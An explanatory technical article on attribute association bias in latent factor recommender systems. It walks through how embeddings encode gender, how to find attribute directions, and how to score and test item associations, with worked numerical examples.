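# Attribute association bias in latent factor recommender systems: measurement, fairness and correction

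## How a recommender comes to associate items with groups of people

A recommender system chooses which films, songs, products or posts each person sees from a catalogue too large to browse. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which learns from people's behaviour (who played, bought or rated what) and needs no description of the items. A latent factor recommender does this by giving every user and item a vector, a list of numbers also known as an embedding, and recommending the items whose vectors match the user's. What people play and buy differs on average between women and men, and between young and old. The vectors can pick up these differences even if the system has never received anyone's gender or age, and some items then end up closer to one group than to the other. Researchers call this attribute association bias.

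### From behaviour to vectors

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gave the classic account of matrix factorisation. The method starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating or play count in each cell. Most cells are empty because no user has tried more than a small fraction of the items. Matrix factorisation replaces this table with a short vector $p_u$ for each user and $q_i$ for each item, typically with 20 to 100 numbers each at the time. To predict the value in a cell, the system takes the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector, multiplying each pair of corresponding numbers and adding the results.

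$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^\top p_u$$

Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for. In the commonest training method the system runs through the known cells one at a time, computes the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - q_i^\top p_u$, and nudges both vectors:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,p_u - \lambda q_i), \qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,q_i - \lambda p_u)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty that pulls the vectors towards zero so that the model does not fit noise in the data.

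Association begins in this update. When the prediction is too low, the error is positive and the item's vector moves towards the user's. For example, if a user at (1, 0.5) has played a song at (1, 0) three times, the model predicts 1, so the error is 2. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, the song moves to (1.2, 0.1). Its vector now includes a little of whatever the user's second number represents. A song with a mostly female audience repeatedly moves towards women's vectors, while those vectors move towards the songs the women have in common.

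### Four users and four songs

A table small enough to solve by hand shows where the process ends up.

| | A | B | C | D | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1.414, 1) |
| Woman 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1.414, 1) |
| Man 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | (1.414, −1) |
| Man 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | (1.414, −1) |

Singular value decomposition, the linear algebra method most closely related to matrix factorisation, splits a table into patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. This table has exactly two patterns. The stronger, with singular value 8, contributes the average of two plays to every cell. The weaker, with singular value 4, adds one play to the cells that pair women with A or B and men with C or D, and subtracts one from all the others.

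Dividing each singular value evenly between users and items gives the vectors in the last column. Songs A and B get the same vector as the women, (1.414, 1), and songs C and D get the same vector as the men, (1.414, −1). The dot products reproduce the original table. For example, a woman and song A give 1.414² + 1² = 3, and a woman and song C give 1.414² − 1² = 1.

The second number measures a preference for songs A and B over C and D. In this table, it separates the women from the men perfectly, even though gender was never an input. But a third woman who played the four songs 1, 1, 3 and 3 times would get the same numbers as the men. The second number is also the only information the model has about how users differ. Without it, the model predicts two plays for every user and every song, so it can no longer personalize recommendations.

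### Measuring closeness

A dot product grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement. Cosine similarity removes length by dividing it out:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Every vector in the example has length √3, so song A has a cosine of 1 with the women and 0.33 with the men. Most measures of association start from a difference like this.

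The measured gap can change even when the recommendations don't. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that two models can make identical predictions but have different cosines. Multiplying each user's second number by four and dividing each song's by four puts the women at (1.414, 4) and song A at (1.414, 0.25). All the dot products, and therefore all the recommendations, stay the same. But the cosine between the women and song A drops from 1 to 0.49, and between the men and song A from 0.33 to 0.16, which halves the gap.

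Whether a real model has this freedom depends on its training penalty. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, every such rescaling is an equally good solution and the cosines are arbitrary. The usual penalty applies to users and items separately, which forces the even split used in the example and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best guide to similarity. The cosines also depend on the strength of the penalty. In Steck and colleagues' solution, every singular value shrinks by $\lambda$, so weak patterns lose the largest share of their strength. At $\lambda = 2$ the cosine between the men and song A rises from 0.33 to 0.5, and at $\lambda = 4$ the second pattern vanishes, which removes both gender and everything personal from the recommendations.

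Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that cosine is sound and that the problem comes from how models are trained. If the system keeps all vectors at length one during training, the dot product it fits is already the cosine between user and item, so rescaling cannot change one without changing the other. Adjusting the lengths after training does not help. Bouhsine concedes that the problem exists for classic matrix factorisation and for newer models that train on unnormalised dot products, which are the systems in which people most often look for association. A cosine from one of these systems means little without a statement of how the model was trained.

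Rotating all the vectors together changes none of their dot products or cosines, so gender doesn't have to occupy a single position as it does in the four-user example. In practice it may be spread over many of the numbers, which affects how to search for it.

### The same thing in real data

Koren and colleagues found a pattern close to the toy result in the Netflix Prize data, which contained more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 anonymous customers. Lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, were at one end of the strongest factor. More serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*, were at the other. The researchers interpreted the factor from the film titles, so the result shows that it separates films by intended audience, but not how well it would separate actual women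 from men.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a plain matrix factorisation model on ratings of Amazon fashion products, treating any rating as a sign of interest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to re-express each item vector through 50 features, of which only a few are active at once. Neither model saw product categories during training, but six of the features responded consistently to women's clothing, lingerie and shoes. Here too, the labels describe the products rather than the shoppers. When the researchers increased these six features by half, the share of women's products in 50 users' recommendations rose from 53% to 54%. When they reduced them by half, it fell to 52%. The features therefore influenced the recommendations only slightly.

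Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, tested whether a recommender's user vectors reveal gender and age. They trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M, a public set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users who had stated their gender and age, but withheld both attributes from it. Then they trained a classifier to guess gender from the finished user vectors. Guessing "male" every time would have been right for 71.7% of users. The classifier did modestly better, reaching 77.0% with vectors of ten numbers and rising to 77.8% with vectors of fifty. For age, in seven brackets, it reached 44.9% against a baseline of 34.7%.

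They also offer a proof that some such leak is unavoidable. Write $v$ for what a user does, $\hat v$ for the system's prediction and $d$ for a trait such as gender. $H(v \mid d)$ is the uncertainty about behaviour that remains once the trait is known, and $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. Then

$$I(v;\hat v) > H(v \mid d) \;\Rightarrow\; I(\hat v; d) > 0, \qquad I(p_u; d) \ge I(\hat v; d)$$

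If a prediction removes more uncertainty about a user's behaviour than remains once the trait is known, it must contain information about the trait, and the user vector must contain at least as much. In the four-user table, gender fully determines how often someone plays song A, so any prediction better than a guess reveals information about gender. With real tastes, gender leaves most of the uncertainty in place, so only an almost perfect predictor meets the condition. Resheff and colleagues extend their conclusion to "any meaningful recommendation system", which seems to go further than the theorem does. For ordinary recommenders, the conclusion depends on experiments like theirs.

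### Definition and neighbours

Beattie, Lin and colleagues at the audio-streaming company Spotify named attribute association bias in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (2023). They define it as present when user or item vectors show significant levels of association with an explicit or implicit attribute. A sensitive attribute is one, such as gender, age or ethnicity, for which unequal treatment is a concern. The framework works with two opposed groups at a time. It sets no general threshold for correcting an association, because they think that depends on the case. "Bias" here means a statistical skew that can produce harm. Whether it causes representational harm, for instance by reinforcing a stereotype, is a separate question.

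An association is explicit when the attribute is an input to the model. In the method Koren and colleagues described, the system learns an extra vector for each gender, age group, postcode or income level and adds the relevant ones to the user's own vector. The image-sharing platform Pinterest feeds demographics into the model that produces its user vectors for advertising (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking*). An association is implicit when the model infers it from behaviour, as in the four-user table. A system can have both kinds, and removing the attribute from the inputs addresses only the explicit kind. Beattie and colleagues still found gender in a podcast recommender after they had removed it as an input. Unlike a user, a podcast cannot have a recorded gender, so its association with women or men comes through its listeners.

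The idea came from language research on word embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns for words based on the words that appear near them. Researchers had found that the vectors for words like "nurse" and "scientist" lay closer to one gender's words than to the other's. These tests relied on existing word pairs such as "man" and "woman", and the lack of such pairs among users is one reason the methods needed adapting for recommenders.

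Recommender research has mostly studied other kinds of unfairness, which are easily confused with attribute association bias. Popularity bias favours items that already have a large audience. If all four users in the example also played a song E ten times, it would crowd out the other songs but be equally close to the women and the men. Unequal exposure affects the people who make the items. Beattie and colleagues cite earlier work on how book recommendations are distributed by the author's gender, which concerns whose books get a place on the list, regardless of who is reading it. Unequal accuracy means that the system serves some users worse than others. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, note that models at Meta often perform worse for people with short histories. A group with many newcomers would get worse recommendations even if no item were more closely associated with one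 group than another.

The original four-song table has none of these three faults. Each song has eight plays, and the model predicts every cell exactly for both women and men. If a woman had made songs A and C and a man had made B and D, the two creators would also get equal exposure. The model still associates songs with gender, and an audit that checked only for the three faults would miss this.

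### Where the vectors go

In a large company, the vectors are one part of a longer process. According to *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese internet company Tencent, industrial recommenders have for about a decade shared a design that narrows down the catalogue in stages. In the usual version, described in *E2E-GRec* (2025), candidate generation, or retrieval, cuts billions of items to a small set of plausible ones. Ranking then scores those with a heavier model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

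Vectors matter most in the retrieval stage. *OneMall* (2026), which describes the shopping service of the video platform Kuaishou, explains that retrieval there uses a "two-tower" model, in which one network turns the user into a vector and another does the same for the item. The model leaves out any feature that combines the two. The ranking model can use all features, including combined ones such as how often the user has recently clicked on items with the same tag. It is much more accurate than the retrieval model, but it can only rank the items that retrieval selects. If a vector's lean towards one group keeps an item out of a user's candidates, improving the ranking model will not get that item recommended.

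Companies also reuse these vectors in other models. Liu and colleagues report that Pinterest uses them both to search for candidate ads and as inputs to ranking. Each day's version keeps 80% of the previous running average, so an old association would fade only gradually. Zheng and colleagues describe user vectors at Meta that many separate models take as ready-made inputs. The teams that receive such a vector may not know what it encodes. Beattie and colleagues argue that it is plausible that a model using these vectors could repeat or amplify an association, but they left measuring the effect on ranked lists to later work.

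*TGR* reports an industry-wide move towards generative recommenders, which use the architecture of language models and can produce a whole list at once instead of scoring items one by one. This move need not eliminate the vectors. At the delivery company DoorDash, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PALATE*, trained a GPT-style model to predict which businesses a customer would turn to next. They extracted a single vector of 256 numbers for each customer, which is refreshed daily and reused for ads on both the home page and the search page. The model also supplies a vector for every business, and the ad ranker receives both vectors and their cosine similarity.

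## Finding an attribute as a direction in the vector space

In the four-user table, the second number of each vector represented gender, but a real model can spread gender over dozens of numbers. An auditor who wants to know how songs relate to gender therefore has to find the line through the vector space along which women and men differ. This line is called an attribute direction (Beattie and colleagues call it a bias direction). The auditor can use it to identify the users and items furthest towards either end, and as a reference for later measurements. Beattie and colleagues describe three ways to construct one, all of which need a sample of users whose gender is known, even if the recommender never received that information.

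### The difference between group averages

The simplest construction averages the vectors in group A, averages those in group B, and subtracts:

$$g = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} b$$

In the four-user table, the women average (1.414, 1) and the men average (1.414, −1), so their difference $g$ is (0, 2). The first coordinate is 0 because both groups have the same average there. Rotating all the vectors would rotate $g$ with them, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which coordinates encode gender.

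If a recommender scores items by dot product, an item's dot product with $g$ equals its average predicted score among women minus its average predicted score among men. For song A this is 1.414 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, the difference between the women's three plays and the men's one. The stretching that Steck and colleagues used to change cosines doesn't change this number, because it scales the song vectors by the inverse of the scaling it applies to the user vectors. The cosine with $g$ can still change, because it divides by the vectors' lengths, which the stretching alters.

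Beattie and colleagues recommend this method as a starting point because it is the easiest to interpret. They warn that it tends to underestimate bias, since averaging hides the variation within each group. The method also ignores how reliable a difference is. Suppose the averages for women and men differ by 2 on each of two numbers, but the standard deviation within each group is 0.5 for the first number and 5 for the second. The first number predicts a person's gender almost perfectly and the second only very weakly, yet $g$ weights them equally.

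### The normal of a linear classifier

A linear classifier takes reliability into account. It gives each user vector $x$ a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts "woman" if the score is positive and "man" if it is negative. The points that score zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary. Moving a user along $w$ changes the score as fast as possible, while moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change it, so $w$ can serve as the attribute direction.

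Training chooses $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. Beattie and colleagues use a support vector classifier, which in its standard form minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The sum adds a cost for every user who falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps $w$ short, which widens the gap between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified users, and $C$ sets the balance between the two.

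In the example with two unequal numbers, a good classifier relies almost entirely on the first. If the numbers vary independently and follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the best weight for each is its average difference divided by its variance. The weights are therefore 2/0.25 = 8 for the first number and 2/25 = 0.08 for the second. The cosine between this direction and the difference of averages is only 0.71. Both directions are valid, since the difference of averages describes how the groups differ and the classifier's normal is the direction that best separates them.

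The usual evidence that a classifier has found a real pattern is its test accuracy, the share of users held out of training that it labels correctly. Beattie and colleagues hold out 20% of their users for this. Accuracy on the training users is much weaker evidence, because with vectors of 100 numbers, a flat boundary can almost always separate 101 users perfectly, even if their genders were assigned at random. On new users, that classifier would do no better than chance. The podcast study had a milder version of this problem: a classifier trained on 400 hand-picked users labelled 96% of them correctly, but only 74% of the test users. Test accuracy should also be compared with the accuracy achievable by guessing, which is 50% when the two groups are the same size and higher when they aren't, as in the MovieLens data.

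High test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a direction puts items in the right order. The direction can separate the two ends of a scale well but misorder the items in the middle, where most items are likely to be. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, used classifiers to find directions for qualities that people ascribe to films, such as "funny" or "violent". They tested the method on a simulated catalogue of 10,000 items, where they knew how much of each quality every item had. A logistic classifier, which replaces the loss function above with a smooth version, predicted held-out tags with 91% accuracy, but its ordering of the items had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with the true order. The correlation rose to 0.67 when they trained on pairs of items tagged by the same user, which avoids treating one person's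 stricter standard for "violent" as a disagreement about which film is more violent.

A classifier will also use any other difference between the groups. If the women in the sample are younger than the men, $w$ will point partly towards youth, and so will the difference between the groups' average vectors. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, so the auditor has to balance the sample by age or compare women and men of the same age.

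### The main component of paired differences

The third construction comes from language research. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wanted to find a gender direction in word vectors of 300 numbers, learned from Google News. They started with ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and looked for what the differences within the pairs had in common. One pair would not have been enough, because words have other uses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). When they used each pair alone to sort words that crowd workers considered female or male by definition, accuracy ranged from 75% for "Mary" and "John" to 93% for "daughter" and "son".

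To combine the pairs, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Write $d_i = a_i - b_i$ for the difference within pair $i$. Measured from the pair's own midpoint $\mu_i$, the two words lie at $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, so the matrix to analyse is

$$C = \sum_i \sum_{x \in \{a_i, b_i\}} \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_i)(x-\mu_i)^\top = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

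The first principal component is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$, the sum of the squared lengths of the differences $d_i$ when projected onto $v$.

For word vectors, one component explains most of the variance. Responsibly's *Demo*, which reruns the method in an open software library, attributes 60.5% to the first component and 12.7% to the second. Ten random vectors show no such drop. Bolukbasi and colleagues also had evidence from crowd workers that geometry of this kind reflects gender. The positions of occupations along the line from "he" to "she" had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings of how stereotyped those occupations are.

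Standard PCA software subtracts the average from the data before it starts, which can ruin the calculation. If "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" are nearly the same vector, the subtraction removes the gender they share and leaves mostly noise. A blog post, *word2vec gender bias* (2021), describes this problem and solves it by adding a reversed copy of every difference. The average is then zero, and the software gives the same answer as the formula above.

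### Why random pairs of users fail

Users don't come in pairs. "Grandmother" and "grandfather" share almost everything except gender, but no woman in the data has a male counterpart with otherwise identical tastes. The obvious substitute is to pair women and men at random. Let the two groups have averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$, which describe how tastes vary within each group. The average of $d = a - b$ is $\delta = \mu_A - \mu_B$. Because the two users in a pair are independent, their covariances add. Putting these together gives

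$$\mathbb{E}[dd^\top] = \Sigma_A + \Sigma_B + \delta\delta^\top$$

and along any unit vector $v$

$$v^\top\,\mathbb{E}[dd^\top]\,v = \mathrm{Var}_A(v) + \mathrm{Var}_B(v) + (v \cdot \delta)^2$$

Only the last term concerns the attribute. The other two measure ordinary variation in taste, and PCA chooses whichever direction has the largest total.

For example, suppose women average 1 and men average −1 on a number linked to gender, with a variance of 1 in each group. The total for that direction is 1 + 1 + 2² = 6. Another number measures a liking for long songs. Women and men have the same average on it, with a variance of 4 in each group, so the total is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. The first principal component is therefore the liking for long songs, which is unrelated to gender. Adding more pairs makes this wrong answer more certain. If the software subtracts the average difference first, the gender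 total drops from 6 to 2, while the total for long songs stays at 8. The difference of averages points exactly along gender in this example.

Word pairs avoid this problem because their members are not independent. The full formula subtracts the covariance between the two members of a pair, and for words this cancels nearly all the variation they share. When Beattie and colleagues tried random pairs of podcast listeners, they got a direction almost perpendicular to the directions from the other methods.

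Pairing women with men who listen to the same things would remove the differences the auditor is looking for, because a recommender represents users only by their behaviour. Beattie and colleagues instead suggest counterfactual pairs, in which the model produces a user's vector twice, with the recorded gender switched the second time. This works only if the model takes gender as an input, so it can't help with an association the model has learned from behaviour alone.

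### Checking a direction

Each of these methods will return a direction even if the vector space doesn't encode the attribute. Beattie and colleagues therefore require a direction to pass all three of their statistical comparisons.

| Comparison | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| Group A's cosines with the direction, against group B's | The direction doesn't separate the groups, or there is no difference to find |
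| The users' cosines with the direction, against their cosines with a random vector | An arbitrary line would relate to the users just as well |
| The users' cosines with the direction, against random vectors' cosines with it | The users are no more aligned with the direction than arbitrary points are |

The four-user table shows why one comparison isn't enough. The first number in every user's vector is 1.414, because it represents the average number of plays. A direction along that number has a cosine of 0.82 with all four users, far from the average of zero for random vectors. With enough users to test, it would pass the comparisons with random vectors. But it fails the comparison between groups, because its cosine is the same with women as with men. In the podcast study, the direction from random pairs separated women from men but failed the comparison in the last row of the table.

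When the sample is large, even a small difference can pass the significance test. Beattie and colleagues had 9,500 women and 9,500 men and required a p-value below 0.0033, a threshold they made stricter because they ran many tests. In a simple comparison of two averages at that sample size, a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations would pass.

The framework is also somewhat circular, because it tests a direction on the same two groups that define it. Suppose an auditor splits 400 women at random into two groups of 200, and their vectors contain 100 independent numbers with equal spread. The group averages will differ slightly by chance on every number. Together, these small differences put the two groups about one standard deviation apart along the line between their averages. A comparison between the groups would find this difference highly significant, although it is due only to chance.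 Building the direction from half the users and testing it on the other half removes the problem.

Beattie and colleagues suggest plotting the vectors before doing any tests. They use the first two principal components rather than t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data that mainly keeps close neighbours together. t-SNE distorts larger distances, so a wide gap between women and men on the plot may mean very little. It also has no rule for placing new points, whereas an auditor can calculate principal components from users and then place podcasts on the same axes. However, they plotted the 200 women and 200 men with the most extreme positions along the gender direction, so those two groups were bound to look separate. The positions of the podcasts are more informative because the podcasts weren't selected by their position along that direction.

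### Is an attribute one direction?

Subtracting one average vector from another always gives a single direction, but it is harder to establish whether the model represents gender as one.

A single direction can't represent some attributes. The averages of seven age brackets, for example, can differ along as many as six independent directions, and a line from young to old would miss songs that are most popular with people in their forties. For this reason, Beattie's dissertation *Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms*, which extends the podcast work, experiments with age and adds methods for attributes with more than two groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues also allowed for a gender subspace of several dimensions but found that one was enough for their word pairs.

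Treating an attribute as a straight line also limits what a model can express. Göpfert and colleagues point out that if "violent" is a direction in a model that uses dot products, each user's predicted preference must either rise or fall as violence increases, so the model can't represent someone who prefers moderately violent films. To look for curved attributes, they trained classifiers on the inner layers of a neural recommender instead of on its final vectors. For 164 common tags in a MovieLens set of 20 million ratings, this raised the logistic classifier's accuracy from 72.7% to 74.5%, so a straight line was already a decent approximation for most tags. They found a different problem with words like "funny", which one person uses for slapstick and another for political satire. One label can then stand for two directions, and a classifier trained on everyone's tags will find a direction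 somewhere between them.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, give a reason to expect many directions. The Amazon researchers model a user's vector as a weighted sum of a few patterns of behaviour, such as those of dog lovers or new parents:

$$u \approx \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction for pattern $k$ and $w_k$ is its share of the user's behaviour. If this is right, the gap between the average woman and the average man is

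$$\delta \approx \sum_k \left(\bar w_k^{A} - \bar w_k^{B}\right) d_k$$

so the gender direction is a blend of every pattern that is more common in one group than in the other. Say women's behaviour includes more gardening on average and men's more board games, and the groups are otherwise alike. The direction then runs from board games to gardening, and a man who gardens a lot lies at the "female" end. The direction describes the two populations correctly, but it contains nothing about gender beyond these hobbies.

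To test whether the patterns can be recovered, Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 fictional shoppers, each combining two to six of 75 patterns. PCA recovered at most 9% of the patterns, because its components must be at right angles to each other, and overlapping patterns like "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista" aren't. Sparse autoencoders similar to Alfasi and colleagues' recovered most of them. The shoppers' vectors were averages of their purchases, so the data fitted the theory by construction. In a harder test with vectors from a recommender trained on the same histories, the autoencoder still recovered 73 of the 75 patterns.

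Other researchers have questioned sparse autoencoders, finding that versions with largely random features can do as well as trained ones on language models. Kozaczuk and colleagues saw the same thing in their own data, but only when the features greatly outnumbered the entries in each vector. The evidence for real shoppers is less direct because nobody knows the true patterns. Researchers can instead check whether the features have a recognisable meaning and whether changing them changes the recommendations. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) reports success on both checks for a recommender with a built-in sparse autoencoder, where most features corresponded to a single concept.

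The closest attempt for gender is the Amazon Fashion study by Alfasi and colleagues. Six of its features responded to women's products, which suggests several related directions rather than one. A language model labelled each feature from the names and categories of the 25 products that activated it most. Scaling the six features up or down by half moved the share of women's products by only about one percentage point, or half a product in a list of 50. About 97% of each list stayed the same, and those products moved by roughly one place. With only 50 users and no comparison that scaled six unrelated features, it is hard to know how much of this small shift to attribute to these features in particular. Larger multipliers, up to 16, kept moving the share in the same direction, which makes pure chance less likely. The paper is also unclear about what the researchers changed, since it describes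 scaling user representations although they had trained the autoencoder on products.

The labels describe products, not shoppers, so even a much larger effect would not have shown that the features represent gender. Weakening the six features made bras, lingerie and flat shoes rarer in the recommendations and jeans and athletic wear more common, but a model that had learned only about types of clothing would behave the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would need to know shoppers' gender and test whether the six features still differ between women and men who buy similar clothes.

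## Scoring how strongly items are associated with a group

An attribute direction describes how women and men differ in the vector space. An auditor also needs a score for how strongly a song or genre is associated with either group. Beattie and colleagues adapted two such scores from research on word embeddings. One averages an item's similarity to the members of each group, and the other compares the item with an attribute direction.

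### Two scores for words

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. People pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones faster than the reverse. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity between word vectors. A word's score is its average cosine with a list of pleasant words minus its average cosine with a list of unpleasant words. The researchers compared the scores of 25 flowers with those of 25 insects.

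Tests on word vectors learned from a large web crawl reproduced all eight of the psychological findings tried. These included harmless associations, such as a preference for flowers, and stereotypes, such as linking male names more strongly with careers and female names more strongly with family.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement. It uses the main component of paired differences, such as "man" minus "woman", as a direction $b$ of length one. A word's score is its dot product with $b$, which keeps the length of the word's vector. Many word embedding models factorise a table of how often words occur together, much as a recommender factorises a table of plays. If the model reproduces its table exactly, and some technical conditions hold, then for a single pair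 $(x, y)$

$$w \cdot b \;\propto\; \log\frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)}$$

where $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability of finding the word $w$ near $x$. A score of zero therefore means that the word is equally likely to occur near "man" and near "woman". This let Ethayarajh and colleagues compare the vectors with the text behind them. On a scale where negative scores are female, "nurse" went from −0.19 in Wikipedia's text to −1.05 in the vectors, while 200 randomly chosen words became no more gendered on average.

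### The same scores for users and items

In the recommender version, users take the place of the gendered words and items take the place of the words under test. Write $W$ for a group of women, $M$ for a group of men and $q$ for an item. The association score, which Beattie and colleagues call entity attribute association (EAA), is

$$\mathrm{EAA}(q) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{u \in W}\cos(q,u) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u \in M}\cos(q,u)$$

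A positive score means that the item is closer to the women. The group score (GEAA) adds up the scores of a set of items $E$, and the differential score (DEAA) compares two sets:

$$\mathrm{GEAA}(E) = \sum_{q \in E}\mathrm{EAA}(q), \qquad \mathrm{DEAA}(E,P) = \mathrm{GEAA}(E) - \mathrm{GEAA}(P)$$

The effect size expresses the difference between the two sets' average scores in standard deviations:

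$$d = \frac{\mathrm{GEAA}(E)/|E| \;-\; \mathrm{GEAA}(P)/|P|}{\text{standard deviation of } \mathrm{EAA}(q) \text{ over all items in } E \text{ and } P}$$

The direction score (R-RIPA) uses an attribute direction $\psi$ that the auditor has already found:

$$\text{R-RIPA}(E,\psi) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{q \in E}\cos(q,\psi)$$

R-RIPA has an effect size of the same form, with $\cos(q,\psi)$ in place of the association score. Despite its name, it averages cosines rather than inner products, so it discards the vector length that Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted to keep.

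The four-user example gives these scores:

| | Songs A and B | Songs C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the women | 1 | 1/3 |
| Average cosine with the men | 1/3 | 1 |
| Association score of each song | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Group score of the pair | 4/3 | −4/3 |
| Direction score, using the difference of averages | 0.577 | −0.577 |

The differential score is 4/3 + 4/3 = 8/3. The average association scores differ by 4/3 and their standard deviation is 2/3, so the effect size is 2. The direction scores also give an effect size of 2. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of items and would give an effect size of 1.73 here. With hundreds of items, the two versions give almost the same effect size.

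### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test estimates how often a difference this large would arise if the division into two sets were arbitrary. The auditor pools the four songs, splits them into two pairs in every possible way, and recalculates the differential score each time.

| First pair | Second pair | Differential score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 8/3 |
| A, C | B, D | 0 |
| A, D | B, C | 0 |
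| B, C | A, D | 0 |
| B, D | A, C | 0 |
| C, D | A, B | −8/3 |

Only one of the six splits gives a score of at least 8/3, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Even a stronger association between these songs and gender could not give a lower p-value, because the real split always counts as one of the six. With three songs in each set, there are 20 splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. With eight in each set, the size of several of Caliskan and colleagues' word lists, there are 12,870 splits.

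The formula in Caliskan and colleagues' paper counts only splits with a strictly larger difference than the real split, so it doesn't count the real split itself. The p-value here would therefore be 0, although a random split would produce this result one time in six.

Swapping songs between sets tests whether the two sets differ. To test a single song, which has no second set to swap with, the auditor can shuffle the users' gender labels and recalculate the song's association score. With two women and two men, there are again six possible splits, and the p-value for song A is again 1/6.

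### Why the two scores agree

If $\hat q$ and $\hat u$ are the item's and user's vectors scaled to length one, the association score becomes

$$\mathrm{EAA}(q) = \hat q \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{u \in W}\hat u \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u \in M}\hat u$$

An item's association score is therefore its unit vector multiplied by the difference between the groups' average unit vectors. Since $\hat q \cdot \delta = \lVert\delta\rVert\cos(q,\delta)$, averaging over a set gives

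$$\frac{\mathrm{GEAA}(E)}{|E|} = \lVert\delta\rVert \times \text{R-RIPA}(E,\delta)$$

In the example, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is 1.155, and 1.155 × 0.577 = 0.667. The length of $\delta$ is the same for every item, so it cancels out of the effect size.

The usual difference-of-averages direction differs slightly from $\delta$ because it averages the users' vectors at their original lengths, which gives users with long vectors more weight. The difference may matter little in practice. In the podcast study, the effect sizes were 1.81 for the association score and 1.808 for the direction score.

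Agreement between the two scores therefore doesn't confirm either one. The direction score adds information only when the direction comes from another method, such as a classifier. Beattie and colleagues suggest that the direction score may be less sensitive to outliers than scores based on group averages, but this can't be true when the direction is a difference of group averages.

### What sums and effect sizes conceal

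Because the group score is a sum, it grows with the number of items. A thousand songs that each score 0.01 have a group score of 10, while ten songs that each score 0.5 have a group score of 5. Dividing by the number of songs corrects for this. Caliskan and colleagues avoided the issue by using target sets of equal size, and *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies WEAT to many languages, changed the test statistic to allow for sets of unequal size.

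Using sums instead of averages does not change the p-value of a one-sided permutation test, provided that every split keeps the original set sizes. The total score $T$ of all the items is fixed, so the differential score equals $2\,\mathrm{GEAA}(E) - T$ and rises with $\mathrm{GEAA}(E)$. The difference between the averages also rises with $\mathrm{GEAA}(E)$, so both versions rank the splits in the same order.

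The effect size has a different weakness. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average scores of two equally large sets, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within them. Then

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \Delta^2/4}}$$

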